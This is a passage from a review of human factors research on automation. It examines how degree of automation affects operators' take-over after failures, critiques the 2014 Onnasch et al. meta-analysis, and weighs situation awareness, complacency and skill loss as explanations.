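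At one of these levels, which Kaber and Endsley call batch processing, the student made all the choices, devising the strategy and selecting the targets, and the computer only carried out the queue. While it worked, batch processing let students deal with considerably more targets than manual control did, but it is one of the two levels that Kaber and Endsley single out for poor take-over.

The other level with poor take-over was automated decision making, in which the person and the computer generated strategies together and the computer chose one and carried it out. It was also among the levels at which students best understood the state of the task. Kaber and Endsley measured understanding and take-over in separate trials, but the results suggest that good situation awareness doesn't guarantee a good take-over.

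Both levels are below supervisory control and full automation, which leave more to the computer and where the trade-off would predict the worst take-over. The experiment therefore suggests that what people are doing when the automation stops can matter more than how much of the work it has taken over. With 30 students and ten levels, however, there is little data on any one level. A person who takes over for a minute and knows that the computer will soon return is also in a different position from a doctor whose software has failed for the day.

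*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) covers the same kind of ten-level control task. Manzey and colleagues cite it for the finding that take-over problems arose particularly with aids that helped carry out actions.

### When nobody announces the failure

The students in Berlin knew in the last block that they had no aid, but at work the automation may miss a case without the operator knowing. Kaber and Endsley describe the 1987 crash of a Northwest Airlines MD-80 at Detroit that killed all but one of the people on board. The crew had not set the wing flaps and slats correctly for take-off, and the warning system that should have alerted them did not work. They relied on the warning and failed to check for themselves.

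Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) measured how people handle missed cases in a much larger experiment, reported in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*. They had 204 undergraduates manage simulated air traffic. The students accepted aircraft into their sector, handed them off as they left, and prevented conflicts, in which two aircraft would come within five nautical miles of each other horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically.

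Half the students had an aid that highlighted every pair of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths. Some of these pairs would pass safely, so the student had to judge which pairs were in conflict and tell one aircraft in each to climb. The other half had automation that told one aircraft in each conflicting pair to climb 1,000 feet and logged the change. All the students had first practised for half an hour without automation.

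Three half-hour scenarios contained 30 conflicts in total, and the automation missed the same six in both conditions. The highlighting aid did not highlight them, and the more automated system did not resolve them. The display did not indicate these failures in either condition.

Students with the more automated system took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts it had missed. The standardised difference was 0.46, so the average student in this group was slower than roughly two thirds of the students with the highlighting aid. In 12.1 seconds, an aircraft flying at 510 knots, the speed in the researchers' example, covers about 1.7 nautical miles, a third of the minimum horizontal separation.

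The groups did not differ significantly in how many of the missed conflicts they resolved. The disadvantage was a delay, as in Endsley and Kiris's study, and this delay was not shown to cause more breaches of separation. It might do so in busier airspace or when conflicts develop faster.

The measured time includes both noticing the conflict and acting on it, and noticing probably accounts for much of the difference. Students with the highlighting aid resolved conflicts by hand throughout, so when the aid missed one, they had to respond as usual but without a highlight to prompt them. For the other group, missed conflicts were rare, occurring six times in an hour and a half.

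Some of the speed of the students with the highlighting aid may also reflect a greater readiness to intervene rather than a better grasp of the traffic. They intervened more often than the other students when two aircraft were going to pass safely, and people who act on weaker evidence act sooner. Griffiths and colleagues report these false alarms but do not estimate how much of the difference in speed this readiness explains.

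Students did better with one aid than with the other, but the study had no group that worked by hand throughout, so it is unclear whether either aid left them slower than students who never had automation. The researchers mainly wanted to know whether fatigue, workload and trust predict how well a person will take over, which matters for systems that adapt to their operator.

### Where the cost begins

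Most of these experiments found that some forms of automation make it harder to take over. The results are less consistent about which stage is responsible, partly because several of the experiments compared aids that differed by more than one stage.

| Experiment | Where the cost of taking over appeared |
|---|---|
| Endsley and Kiris | With the expert system, most of all when it acted with the person's consent |
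| Kaber and Endsley | Within action implementation, when students queued targets for the computer |
| Lorenz and colleagues | Not between decision selection and action implementation, where take-over reportedly improved |
| Reichenbach and colleagues | Somewhere beyond information analysis |
| Manzey and colleagues | Between decision selection and action implementation |
| Griffiths and colleagues | Somewhere between information analysis and action implementation |

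Griffiths and colleagues have by far the largest sample, but their more automated system both chose the response and carried it out, so their result can't show whether the delay came from automating the choice, the action, or both.

Manzey and colleagues tested whether recommendations alone make people worse at taking over. They compared an aid that only gave a diagnosis with one that also recommended actions, and left the action to the person in both cases. Students who had received recommendations improved at manual control about as much as those who had received only a diagnosis. People were worse at taking over after batch processing, in which the person chooses and the machine acts. Both results suggest that people become worse at taking over when they stop carrying out the actions themselves.

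That conclusion rests on small groups of students. The Berlin experiment had 14 people using each aid, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect of recommendations. The conclusion also conflicts with the meta-analysis behind the routine-failure trade-off, which places the boundary one stage earlier, between information analysis and decision selection.

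## Pooling the studies: the 2014 meta-analysis

Several of the experiments described so far had nine to 14 people in each group. With groups that small, an experiment can easily miss a real effect or produce a spurious one. Researchers try to get round this by combining many studies in a meta-analysis. In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey published a meta-analysis of 18 experiments on the degree of automation. It is the main statistical evidence for the routine-failure trade-off, and the source of the idea that problems begin when automation moves from analysing information to selecting decisions.

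The four researchers wrote that conventional wisdom about the trade-off had become "statistical wisdom". Their averages go in the predicted direction for both routine performance and taking over by hand. But the evidence for the boundary is much weaker than the published number suggests, and the pooled measure of failure leaves out wrong advice.

### How the researchers combined the experiments

An ordinary meta-analysis averages effect sizes, which use a common unit to express how large a difference each study found. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, and dropping the others would have removed much of the data, so the researchers used rank orders instead.

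1. They searched databases, journals and conference proceedings from 1990 onwards, and asked colleagues for reports that publishers did not carry. They kept every study that compared at least two degrees of automation.
2. One of them ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation, and two others checked the ranking. Working by hand was always rank 0, the least automated aid was rank 1, and so on. None of the 18 experiments contained a pair that the ordering cannot rank, such as a complete diagnosis against a menu of treatments.
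3. They then ranked the same conditions by how well people did. Two conditions received different ranks only if they differed significantly at the 5% level. Otherwise they tied.
4. For each experiment, they calculated Kendall's tau, a number that expresses how far two rankings agree. It is +1 if the rankings match, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and 0 if there is no tendency either way.
5. They averaged the taus, counting each experiment equally, and used a t test to see whether the average differed from zero. The test was one-tailed, which means that it looked for a difference only in the predicted direction and needed less evidence to find one.

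They went through these steps for six outcomes. The one that represents failure is take-over performance after a complete breakdown of the automation.

### One tau worked out

The Berlin life-support experiment by Manzey and colleagues is one of the 18 studies. After the aids were gone, students whose aid had carried out the repairs controlled the oxygen worse than the other two groups, which tied. Tau compares the aids two at a time, scoring each pair +1 if people did better after using the more automated aid, −1 if they did worse, and 0 if they tied.

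| Pair of aids | Take-over after the more automated of the two | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only, and diagnosis with recommendations | Tie | 0 |
| Diagnosis only, and aid that also acts | Worse | −1 |
| Diagnosis with recommendations, and aid that also acts | Worse | −1 |

The scores add up to −2. Without ties, we would divide this by the number of pairs (three). With ties, we multiply the number of pairs that differ in degree of automation (three) by the number that differ in performance (two), and divide −2 by the square root of the result. So tau is −2 / √(3 × 2), or −0.82, which matches the published table.

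Suppose that performance had dropped one stage earlier, so that students who received recommendations did as badly as those whose aid also acted. The first two rows would be "worse" and the third a tie. The scores would still add up to −2, and tau would still be −0.82. A single tau can therefore show that people tended to do worse with more automation, but not at which stage they began to do worse.

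Tau also doesn't measure how much worse people did. An extra ten seconds with the oxygen out of range counts the same as an extra ten minutes, if both differences are statistically significant. In an experiment with two conditions, tau can only be −1, 0 or +1, so a modest but significant difference between two aids gets the most extreme value on the scale.

### When the comparison is with no aid at all

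Many of the experiments had a group that worked by hand, and the researchers included it in the rankings as rank 0, which affects what the routine figures mean. Suppose three aids with different degrees of automation help equally, and a fourth group has no aid. Each aid does better than working by hand, so those three pairs score +1, and the three aids tie with one another. Tau is then 3 / √(6 × 3), or +0.71, although the more automated aids were no better than the least automated one.

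The table gives exactly this value for Crocoll and Coury's aircraft-identification experiment, in which all three versions of the aid helped about equally when they were right. The experiment counts as fairly strong evidence that more automation improves routine performance, but on that point it showed only that an aid is better than none.

The table gives the Berlin experiment a similar value for another outcome, −0.71 for situation awareness. The formula produces this value if three aids leave people equally worse off than working by hand. That matches the students' response to the false diagnosis, which did not differ significantly between the aids, while 13 of the 14 students without an aid identified the fault correctly. The researchers counted errors of this kind as signs of lost situation awareness. If the value does come from these errors, it reflects the harm of having any aid and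 does not show whether a more automated aid does more harm.

The −0.82 in the worked example does compare more automation with less, because all three conditions involved an aid.

### The averages

The published averages for five of the outcomes are below. The average for the sixth, performance on side tasks after a breakdown, was zero, based on three studies.

| Outcome | Studies | Average tau | Published *p* value |
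|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 | 0.0005 |
| Take-over performance | 9 | −0.34 | 0.031 |
| Side tasks while the automation worked | 8 | +0.29 | 0.042 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 | 0.056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.049 |

The paper's text gives the side-task average as +0.03, but this is a misprint. The eight values in the table average +0.29.

The result for routine performance is the most secure. Only one of the 16 studies, an experiment by Calhoun and others on planning routes for drones, found that people did worse with more automation. Even if some of the taus mainly compare an aid with no aid, the studies taken together are not evidence that automation makes routine work worse.

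Two of the *p* values do not match the t statistics printed beside them. For workload, the table gives t = −1.284 from 12 studies. The one-tailed *p* value for that result is about 0.11, twice the published figure, so the evidence that more automation reduces workload is weaker than it seems. For situation awareness, t = −1.809 from 11 studies gives a *p* value of 0.0503, which moves the result from just inside the usual 5% limit to just outside. The researchers advised caution about situation awareness because they had so few studies. Five of the 11 found that it declined with more automation, four found no effect and two found that it improved.

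The largest decline came from an experiment that was unpublished at the time. Li, Wickens and colleagues had people control a simulated robotic arm with automation that worked at different stages, in routine and unexpected conditions. In the meta-analysis, this experiment has the most extreme possible value on all three outcomes it supplied data for: +1 for routine performance and −1 for workload and situation awareness.

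### How solid is the take-over result?

The relevant figure for automation failures is the −0.34 for take-over performance. Five of the nine studies found that people took over worse after more automation, and three found practically no relationship. The ninth, one of two 2002 papers by Lorenz and others, has a value of +0.33. The other has −0.33, so the two cancel out. These opposite results from the same team may explain why later accounts disagree about whether Lorenz's more automated aid helped people take over.

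A t test assumes that the nine studies are independent, but they are not entirely so. Endsley, Kaber or both worked on four of them, Lorenz's team produced two and the Berlin group produced two more. Researchers who reuse a task, measure or type of participant can get similar results for reasons unrelated to automation in general.

The result also depends heavily on the two Berlin studies, which came from one laboratory and used one simulated life-support system. Recalculating from the published table without them gives an average of −0.17 for the remaining seven studies, with a *p* value of about 0.14. This does not refute the take-over claim, because leaving out the studies that best fit a hypothesis will always weaken the support for it.

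The researchers point out that they may have underestimated the trends, because they counted differences that narrowly missed significance as no difference. Small experiments often miss real differences, and each miss pulls the average towards zero. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning apply the same ranking procedure to their own data but say they have "lingering questions" about whether it can support conclusions about the degree of automation. They also object that most of the participants were students.

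They also doubt the ranking of the systems. They argue that protection systems, controllers, scripts and programs work in combination in process plants, and that placing such a combination on a single scale is guesswork. The 18 experiments avoided this difficulty because the experimenters had built the aids to differ in an orderly way. A plant manager who wants to apply the average to two real control systems may not know which is more automated.

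### The wrong-advice results that the average leaves out

The 18 studies include three of the experiments that compared mistaken recommendations with mistaken descriptions: Crocoll and Coury's study of aircraft identification, Sarter and Schroeder's icing study, and the simulated battle by Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman. All three found that mistaken recommendations could do more damage, but the pooled measure of failure includes none of those findings.

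The reason is that the pooled measure covers only complete breakdowns, and in these three experiments the automation kept running and gave wrong answers. The table therefore includes them only for what happened when things were going well, or for how hard people had to work:

| Experiment | Routine performance | Side tasks | Workload | Take-over performance | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
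| Crocoll and Coury | +0.71 | – | – | – | – |
| Sarter and Schroeder | +1 | – | – | – | – |
| Rovira and colleagues | +0.84 | +0.71 | −0.33 | – | – |

The meta-analysis could have captured the harm done by wrong advice through another measure, situation awareness. The researchers' definition of losing it included following incorrect advice, so they could have counted the pilots who obeyed a false icing display. But the table has no value for that measure in any of the three experiments.

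This is more puzzling because Wickens and colleagues later wrote that, to be included in the meta-analysis, a study had to measure either performance when the automation unexpectedly failed or situation awareness before the failure. Five of the 18 experiments, including these three, have neither value in the table. The original paper had a looser rule, requiring only one relevant measure of performance.

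Leaving out these three results probably made the case for the trade-off look weaker than it was, since all of them would have supported it. It also means that the average of −0.34 is not evidence about wrong advice. The evidence on wrong advice still consists of a few separate, mostly small experiments that nobody has combined.

### The critical boundary

After calculating the averages, the researchers looked for what might explain why the trade-off was stronger in some experiments than in others. They considered how long people had practised, how many tasks they had at once, whether they were experts, and how the display presented the automation's work. None of these made a clear difference, but with so few studies, the researchers could have missed a real one.

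In six experiments, some aids only gathered or analysed information while others also helped to select the action. For these six, the paper reports that the degree of automation correlated at +0.68 with routine performance and −0.90 with take-over performance. The latter correlation is far stronger than the −0.34 for all nine take-over studies. The researchers concluded that people become much more vulnerable to failures once automation goes beyond analysing information and helps to select the action.

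They also proposed an explanation based on the generation effect, which is people's tendency to remember material better when they have produced it themselves than when they have only read it. On this view, a doctor who has to choose the treatment remains more aware of the patient's condition than one who reads a recommendation, and so copes better when the software shuts down.

The published table has take-over values for only two of the six experiments, so the number that made this finding well known cannot be treated as a result from all six.

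| Experiment | Routine performance | Take-over performance |
|---|---|---|
| Crocoll and Coury | +0.71 | – |
| Cummings and Mitchell | 0 | – |
| Manzey and colleagues | +0.91 | −0.82 |
| Reichenbach and colleagues | +1 | −1 |
| Rovira and colleagues | +0.84 | – |
| Sarter and Schroeder | +1 | – |
| Average recalculated from the table | +0.74 | −0.91 |
| Average published in the paper | +0.68 | −0.90 |

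The recalculated take-over average matches the published one, allowing for rounding, so the −0.90 evidently comes from these two experiments. The routine averages differ slightly, and the paper does not explain why. Both experiments come from the Berlin laboratory and use the same simulated life-support system.

The performance loss did not appear at the boundary in either experiment. In the one by Manzey and colleagues, it appeared one stage later, with the aid that carried out the actions. As the worked example showed, tau would have been the same in either case, so a loss at action implementation could be counted as evidence for a boundary at decision selection.

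Reichenbach and colleagues gave 32 engineering students either an aid that only diagnosed faults or one that also carried out the repair after confirmation. These aids differed by two stages of automation. Because no aid recommended actions and left the student to perform them, the researchers could not have located the boundary.

Their take-over result also has the most extreme value possible, −1, even though the effect was borderline and mainly concerned people who had missed a night's sleep. Each student worked one session by day and another in the early morning after more than 20 hours awake. Once the aid was gone, students who had used the more automated version were slower to identify faults at night than by day, while the other students showed no such difference. Tests of this pattern gave *p* = 0.05 for the time taken to identify faults and *p* < 0.09 for control of the oxygen.

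Endsley and Kiris's navigation study, which the researchers did not include among the six experiments, also shows a strong decline in take-over performance, with a tau of −0.84.

The disagreement between the meta-analysis and the individual take-over experiments therefore mostly disappears. The meta-analysis contains no separate evidence that recommendations make people worse at taking over. Only one experiment in the boundary analysis tested this directly, and it was small and found no such effect.

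Automating the choice of action may still matter when the advice is wrong. The icing and battle experiments compared systems that choose an action with systems that don't, so they support this better than the −0.90, which doesn't include their data. However, they tested how well people catch the automation's mistakes rather than how well they take over from it.

### Is a medium degree of automation best?

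Some earlier researchers had recommended a medium degree of automation, thinking it would give people most of the benefit while keeping them involved enough to take over. Endsley and Kiris's results seemed to support this.

The 2014 researchers rejected it as a general rule. In their view, each increase in the degree of automation seems to bring a greater risk of trouble at take-over, so there is no level up to which a designer can add automation without adding risk. They recommended more specifically that people keep some part in both selecting and carrying out the actions if taking over by hand is a serious concern. This might not remove the risk, but could keep it fairly low.

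The averages are not precise enough to prove that every increase in automation worsens performance when the automation fails. Tau would be negative if performance fell a little at each step, but also if it stayed level for several steps and then dropped. The researchers had considered the second possibility when they set out their hypothesis. They reasoned that if performance during failures stayed level up to some high degree of automation, the best design would be at that degree, where people get the most help before performance starts to drop. They later acknowledged that rank data could not show the shape of the curve.

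In the Berlin experiment, results differed little between the aid that diagnosed faults and the aid that also recommended actions. Routine work became faster and take-over became worse with the aid that carried out the actions. On these results, a designer would have to choose between faster routine work and better take-over, as the researchers said, but only when deciding whether the aid should carry out the actions it recommends.

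Given where performance suffered in Berlin, their practical advice is better supported for carrying out actions than for selecting them. For a hospital worried about software outages, this suggests that having nurses set some infusions by hand may matter more than having doctors devise every treatment unaided. However, a few hours of practice with a simulated oxygen supply may be a poor guide to years of clinical work.

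### Later syntheses

Nobody appears to have published a meta-analysis that repeats the 2014 comparison with newer experiments or better measures of effect size. The later syntheses cover related but different questions.

The review *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014) compares a system that controls a car's speed and its distance from the vehicle ahead with one that also steers. When drivers turned to other tasks, their situation awareness was worse with both systems than when they drove by hand. The review treats the two systems as very different in practice, because only highly automated driving lets drivers look away from the road. Both systems carry out actions, so comparing them cannot test for a boundary between automation that analyses information and automation that selects decisions.

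Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, combine studies of how partial automation affects drivers' workload, where they look, and how much they do besides driving. Earlier studies had disagreed about all three. Vasta and Biondi did not set out to examine take-over performance, although looking away from the road could plausibly make it harder to take over.

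The most recent synthesis, *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), covers 87 studies of situation awareness in general, published between 2000 and 2024. The type of task had the strongest association with situation awareness. Situation awareness also had a moderate positive association with how well people perform, which makes it plausible that losing awareness would hurt performance. The synthesis doesn't show whether automation at a later stage causes that loss.

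The most substantial addition to the evidence on take-over since 2014 is the air traffic experiment by Griffiths and colleagues, although it tested cases that the automation missed rather than a complete breakdown. If the 2014 method were applied to it, the students' slower responses with the more automated system would give a tau of −1, and its 204 participants would count no more in the average than the 32 students in the sleep-loss experiment.

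## Lost situation awareness as the explanation

The pooled figures suggest that people take over less well after working with more automation, but they cannot show why. The usual explanation is that people lose track of what is going on.

The explanation is a chain of causes:

1. Automation that chooses the response removes the need to work the situation out.
2. People then look at the evidence less, and they remember less of it because they did not reach the decision themselves.
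3. Their picture of the situation becomes incomplete or out of date.
4. When the automation fails, they notice late and respond badly.

Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, describes much the same chain. He also lists the loss of unused manual skills as a separate cause. A pilot who knows that the aircraft is stalling has good situation awareness but may be too out of practice to recover.

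*Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) recounts an accident that fits the last two links. An Eastern Airlines crew became absorbed in a red light in the cockpit and did not notice that the autopilot had disengaged. The aircraft slowly descended and crashed in clear weather. We can't tell from one accident whether the same crew would have noticed sooner with less automation.

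### Looking less and remembering less

Several studies that Gouraud and colleagues review found that operators looked at the raw data less often when automation was helping them than when they worked by hand. This supports the second link, but only for the difference between having some automation and having none. The trade-off also requires that people look at the raw data less as the automation moves to later stages.

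The Berlin life-support experiment allows that comparison. Manzey and colleagues found that while the aids were right, students opened 93.5% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, with no significant difference between the aids. The exception was the most complex faults, where verifying the diagnosis also meant adjusting the system and watching the effect. Students whose aid carried out the repairs completed fewer of these checks than the others. Most of them opened the readings but skipped the adjustments. These students never had to adjust anything after ordering a repair, and the researchers suggest that the habit of not making adjustments carried over to their checking.

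Students checked less with the most automated aid, but mainly where checking took a lot of work. Adding recommendations to a diagnosis did not reduce checking.

The claim about memory rests on the generation effect, which Wickens sums up as "if you don't act, you can't remember." Gouraud and colleagues cite two air traffic studies that seem consistent with this claim. In Endsley and Rodgers's study, controllers who passively watched recorded traffic were poor at detecting conflicts. In Willems and Truitt's study, controllers who only monitored traffic answered questions about it more slowly, and they recalled less as traffic grew heavier.

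Watching a recording is more passive than approving recommendations, because the controller can't change the outcome. The controllers may also have remembered less simply because they looked less. To isolate the generation effect, an experimenter would have to ensure that people who choose a response and people who approve one look at the same information for the same amount of time.

### How researchers measure awareness

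The best-known method is Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. The experimenter freezes the simulation without warning, hides the displays and asks questions about the situation. A controller might be asked for the relative altitude of a particular flight. On the ward, the questions could be what the patient's blood pressure is, why it is falling and what it will be in ten minutes. The experimenter then compares the answers with the simulation's record.

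This measures what people know separately from how well they perform. But it depends on memory, and a doctor who can't recall the last pulse reading may know exactly where to find it. People who expect questions may also watch more closely than they otherwise would.

Other researchers infer awareness from errors. If a student follows a false diagnosis, they conclude that she had lost track of the system. This reasoning is circular if they then explain the error by lost awareness and have no other evidence that she lost it. Inferring awareness this way also rules out by definition the possibility that she knew the readings contradicted the aid and trusted it anyway.

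The 2014 meta-analysis counted errors of this kind as evidence of lost awareness, so its average correlation of −0.29 between degree of automation and awareness does not rest purely on independent measures of what people knew. Researchers also dispute whether a study of nuclear operators measured awareness at all. In his talk, Wickens called the pooled effect weak and cautioned that the correlation need not be causal.

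### A comparison of all four stages

The most direct test of the chain is the air traffic experiment in *Effects of Automation Types on Air Traffic Controller Situation Awareness and Performance* (Sethumadhavan, 2009). Each of the 72 participants used automation at one of the four stages. When the automation became unreliable, participants who had used automation at any of the three later stages took significantly longer to detect an upcoming collision than those who had used information acquisition automation.

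Sethumadhavan then tested whether awareness accounted for the delay, using a mediation analysis. This splits the total effect of the automation into a part that runs through awareness and a part that does not:

total delay = direct delay + (loss of awareness × delay per point of awareness lost)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people with a later-stage aid detect collisions ten seconds later than people with an earlier-stage aid and score 20 points lower on awareness. Suppose also that, among people with the same aid, detection takes 0.4 seconds longer for each point lower on awareness. Lower awareness then accounts for 20 × 0.4 = 8 of the ten seconds, and other causes account for the remaining two.

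Sethumadhavan found that lower awareness of the aircraft's altitude and destination mediated the poor performance, according to the thesis on this work, *Effects of Levels of Automation on Air Traffic Controller Situation Awareness*.

The delay per point of awareness is the weak part of this estimate, because it comes from comparing people who also differ in other ways. Someone alert and conscientious may know more about the traffic and also spot collisions sooner, even if the knowledge isn't what makes them faster. If each lost point of awareness delayed detection by only 0.1 seconds, awareness would explain two of the ten seconds instead of eight. The thesis also describes its measure of awareness as how much people monitored the aircraft's attributes. A low score could therefore mean that people had stopped checking, which is hard to tell apart from complacency.

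Sethumadhavan concludes that failures do more harm when automation works at higher stages, but the reported difference in delay is between information acquisition and all the later stages. This puts the boundary one stage earlier than the 2014 meta-analysis did, and it does not show that automating the decision was worse than automating the analysis. The task may explain the earlier boundary, because participants had to detect collisions, which is itself information analysis. An aid at that stage would already have been doing the work on which they were later tested. Similarly, the loss in Berlin was in controlling the oxygen, and it appeared with the aid that had been controlling it.

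### Changing awareness on purpose

A stronger test would deliberately raise people's awareness and see whether they then cope better with a failure. Wickens reports experiments by Fitri Trapsilawati in Singapore that come close to this. The 48 participants had air traffic control experience and used an aid that recommended manoeuvres to keep aircraft apart. After several blocks of perfect advice, the aid recommended a manoeuvre that would bring one aircraft into conflict with another.

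An ordinary radar display shows traffic from above, so controllers cannot see vertical positions directly. Half the participants also had a display that showed the traffic from the side. These participants answered more of the freeze questions correctly, and their performance fell much less when the aid failed for the first time.

This fits the idea that awareness protects people. But the side view may also have helped more directly, by letting controllers see the new conflict when they received the bad advice, even without a better picture of the traffic beforehand. The result also can't show that lost awareness is why later-stage automation is riskier, because the researchers did not test failures of a less automated aid.

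In *Situation Awareness Prompts*, Kim, Borst and Mulder tried to keep people aware of traffic by showing them yes-or-no questions about it beside the radar screen. With eight participants, the prompts reduced peaks in workload after the automation failed but did not clearly improve safety or manual control. If lost awareness were the main problem, we might expect the prompts to have helped more. However, eight people are too few to rule out a larger benefit, and the questions may not have covered what the participants needed to know.

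### When awareness holds up or improves

In six of the 11 studies in the meta-analysis that measured situation awareness, it held steady or improved with more automation. This could be because automation also frees time to study the situation, as Lorenz and colleagues argued about their veto aid. The first link in the chain leaves out this effect. Whether awareness rises or falls depends on how people use the freed time.

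In a flight simulator study by Casner and Schooler, which Gouraud and colleagues describe, pilots under high automation tended to think about unrelated matters instead of planning the rest of the flight when they had no need to interact with the system. Gouraud and colleagues suspect that such mind wandering is closely linked to complacency, but they say existing data aren't enough to tell which comes first. People may stop monitoring because they trust the system and then start to daydream, or they may start to daydream first.

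One doctor whose software picks the treatments might use the spare time to examine the patient, while another might think about something unrelated. Measuring awareness alone would show which doctor was better informed, but not that the software caused the difference, since a second task or a dull shift could have the same effect.

### Looking without seeing

The Berlin data suggest that people who look at the evidence do not always know what it shows, contrary to the chain's assumption. Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 followed the one false diagnosis. Seven of them had not opened all the readings they needed to check it, but the other 11 had, and those readings were enough to refute it.

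The students who followed the false diagnosis and those who rejected it had opened a similar share of the necessary readings. While the aid was right, both groups spent about the same time on each reading. When it gave the false diagnosis, the students who rejected it spent much longer on each reading, while those who accepted it kept to their usual pace.

The first group may have taken longer because they noticed the error, since people pause when they notice a contradiction. The timing therefore doesn't establish that the second group erred because they hurried, only that they behaved as if nothing were wrong.

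Manzey and colleagues ran a second experiment to find out what such people had taken in. They gave 88 engineering students the most automated aid and stopped the simulation as soon as each student accepted or rejected a false diagnosis. The students then had to report which readings they had checked and what those readings had shown.

| Students who followed the false diagnosis | First experiment | Second experiment |
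|---|---|---|
| Had not opened all the necessary readings | 7 | 6 |
| Had opened all of them | 11 | 5 |
| Total | 18 of 42 | 11 of 88 |

Four of the five in the second experiment who had opened everything could not correctly report what they had seen. The fifth knew the readings contradicted the aid but could not give a clear reason for following it. Only four of the 77 students who rejected the false diagnosis had trouble recalling the readings.

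The researchers compare this to inattentional blindness, in which people look directly at something and fail to notice it. Three of the four students said that the nitrogen flow was normal when it was much too low. The flow would have been normal if the aid had been right. The students may have misread the value because they expected it to be normal, or they may have taken in very little and worked out a plausible answer when asked. They were questioned only after the decision, which was too late to tell these explanations apart. Students who had found a contradiction also had more reason to remember it.

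Failing to look at information and failing to take it in need different remedies. A hospital could help doctors who never look by requiring them to open the laboratory results before approving a treatment. But a doctor who opens the results out of habit, without taking them in, would meet that requirement and still miss the bleeding. That doctor would also appear careful in the software's log.

Looking without seeing is a loss of awareness, but it differs somewhat from the one in the chain, because these students could have understood the system well until the false diagnosis and then failed to update their understanding. It also doesn't explain why later-stage automation should do more harm, since students in the first experiment followed the false diagnosis about as often with all three aids.

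### The first failure

According to Wickens, people cope especially badly the first time a reliable system fails, because they don't expect it to. The second Berlin experiment tested this by giving half the students a false diagnosis at the start of the session. All the students then received either five or 20 correct diagnoses before a final false one.

Nine of the 44 students (20.4%) who had not met an error before followed the aid's final error, compared with two of the 44 (4.5%) who had. The early failure had a lasting effect on checking. In the groups with 20 correct diagnoses, students who had seen the aid fail went on to open 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for the others. They did not check less as their trust in the aid gradually recovered, though it never reached the other group's level.

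A longer run of correct diagnoses did not make the first failure more dangerous. Six of 22 students followed the false diagnosis after five correct ones, and three of 22 did after 20, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment is therefore evidence that having seen a failure protects people, but not that danger builds up with each success. Twenty diagnoses in two hours may be too few to detect a build-up that could take months or years at work. Because every student had the same aid, we also can't tell from this experiment whether a first failure does more harm at a later stage of automation.

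The meta-analysis's experiment with a simulated robotic arm compared different degrees of automation at a first failure. Some people steered the arm by hand, others steered with an on-screen line marking the recommended path, and the rest had an autopilot that followed the line. After practice and six trials with correct guidance, the guidance on the seventh trial used wrong coordinates, which led the arm into a table. The obstacle warning also failed.

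People with the autopilot did worst at avoiding the table and a no-go area around the hazards. Those with only the line did better, and Wickens reports that the line helped in normal use and hurt performance only minimally when it was wrong. Lost situation awareness is one possible reason for the difference. Another is that fewer human checks remained with the autopilot, because it would hit the table unless somebody intervened, whereas a person following the line had to steer the arm into the table.

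Wickens and his co-workers built a computer model of where people look in order to predict how much worse they would do. In its simplest form, the chance of looking at a display depends on four things:

looking = salience − effort + expectancy + value

Salience is how much the display stands out, and effort is how far the eyes have to travel to reach it. Expectancy is how likely the person thinks the display is to show something new, and value is how much that would matter. A pump at the far end of the ward has high value, but if it never seems to change, a nurse will rarely look at it. An autopilot lowers expectancy because it moves the arm smoothly, which leaves less to watch, and because it has never failed before. The model therefore predicts that people will look less at the display that would reveal an error.

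Its predictions correlated at 0.97 with how people responded to the failure, but the correlation covers only three conditions. With so few points, predictions unrelated to the results would still produce a correlation that high about one time in 13.

A later version also accounted for the automation's reliability, how noticeable the failure was, and whether the aid gave wrong advice or none. The researchers tested it with people who operated the robotic arm while supervising the life-support simulation from Berlin. At the end of the test, the life-support aid unexpectedly gave no diagnosis or guidance. Predicted and actual times correlated at 0.99 for detecting the fault and 0.88 for repairing it.

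These figures come from four conditions, two with the aid working and two with it missing, so the model could do well just by predicting that people are slower without help. The researchers varied the degree of automation on the robotic arm, not on the aid that failed. The test is therefore reasonable evidence that the model can estimate how long people need in a busy setting, but little evidence about whether they cope worse when a later-stage aid fails.

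### Telling the explanations apart

Several other causes could produce the same late or poor response, and more than one can be present at once. For example, someone who stops checking will lose awareness, and someone who notices a failure late will have less time to deal with it.

| Explanation | What goes wrong | A result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Complacency | The person does not check enough | Records show that the person never looked at the evidence |
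| Automation bias despite checking | The person sees a contradiction and follows the advice anyway | The person answers freeze questions correctly but still makes the error |
| Lost awareness | The person has an incomplete or outdated picture | A full briefing at the moment of failure removes the difference between aids |
| Lost manual skill | The person knows what to do but does it badly | The difference remains after a briefing and shrinks with manual practice |
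| Too little time | The person could cope but has to act too soon | The difference disappears when the failure develops slowly |

An experiment by Parasuraman and others (1993), which Gouraud and colleagues review, supports the idea that complacency arises through divided attention. People in a simple flight simulation detected over 70% of engine malfunctions when they monitored the engines by hand. They detected far fewer when automation did the monitoring and they had two other tasks. The drop did not occur when supervising the automation was their only task. Automated monitoring alone therefore did not make people miss more malfunctions, although it should have under a simple version of the chain.

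A lack of manual practice explains the Berlin take-over result better than lost awareness does, because the students who controlled the oxygen worst diagnosed the faults as accurately as the others.

The delay in the air traffic experiment with missed conflicts is harder to interpret, because it could result from less checking, poorer awareness of the traffic, or both.

A briefing would help to separate these causes. When the automation failed, the experimenter would pause the simulation, tell half the participants exactly what state the system was in, and then let everyone continue by hand. If people who had used the later-stage aid caught up after the briefing, their problem was awareness. If they were still slower, they would need more practice, not just a better display.

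## Whether the effect holds for experts at real work

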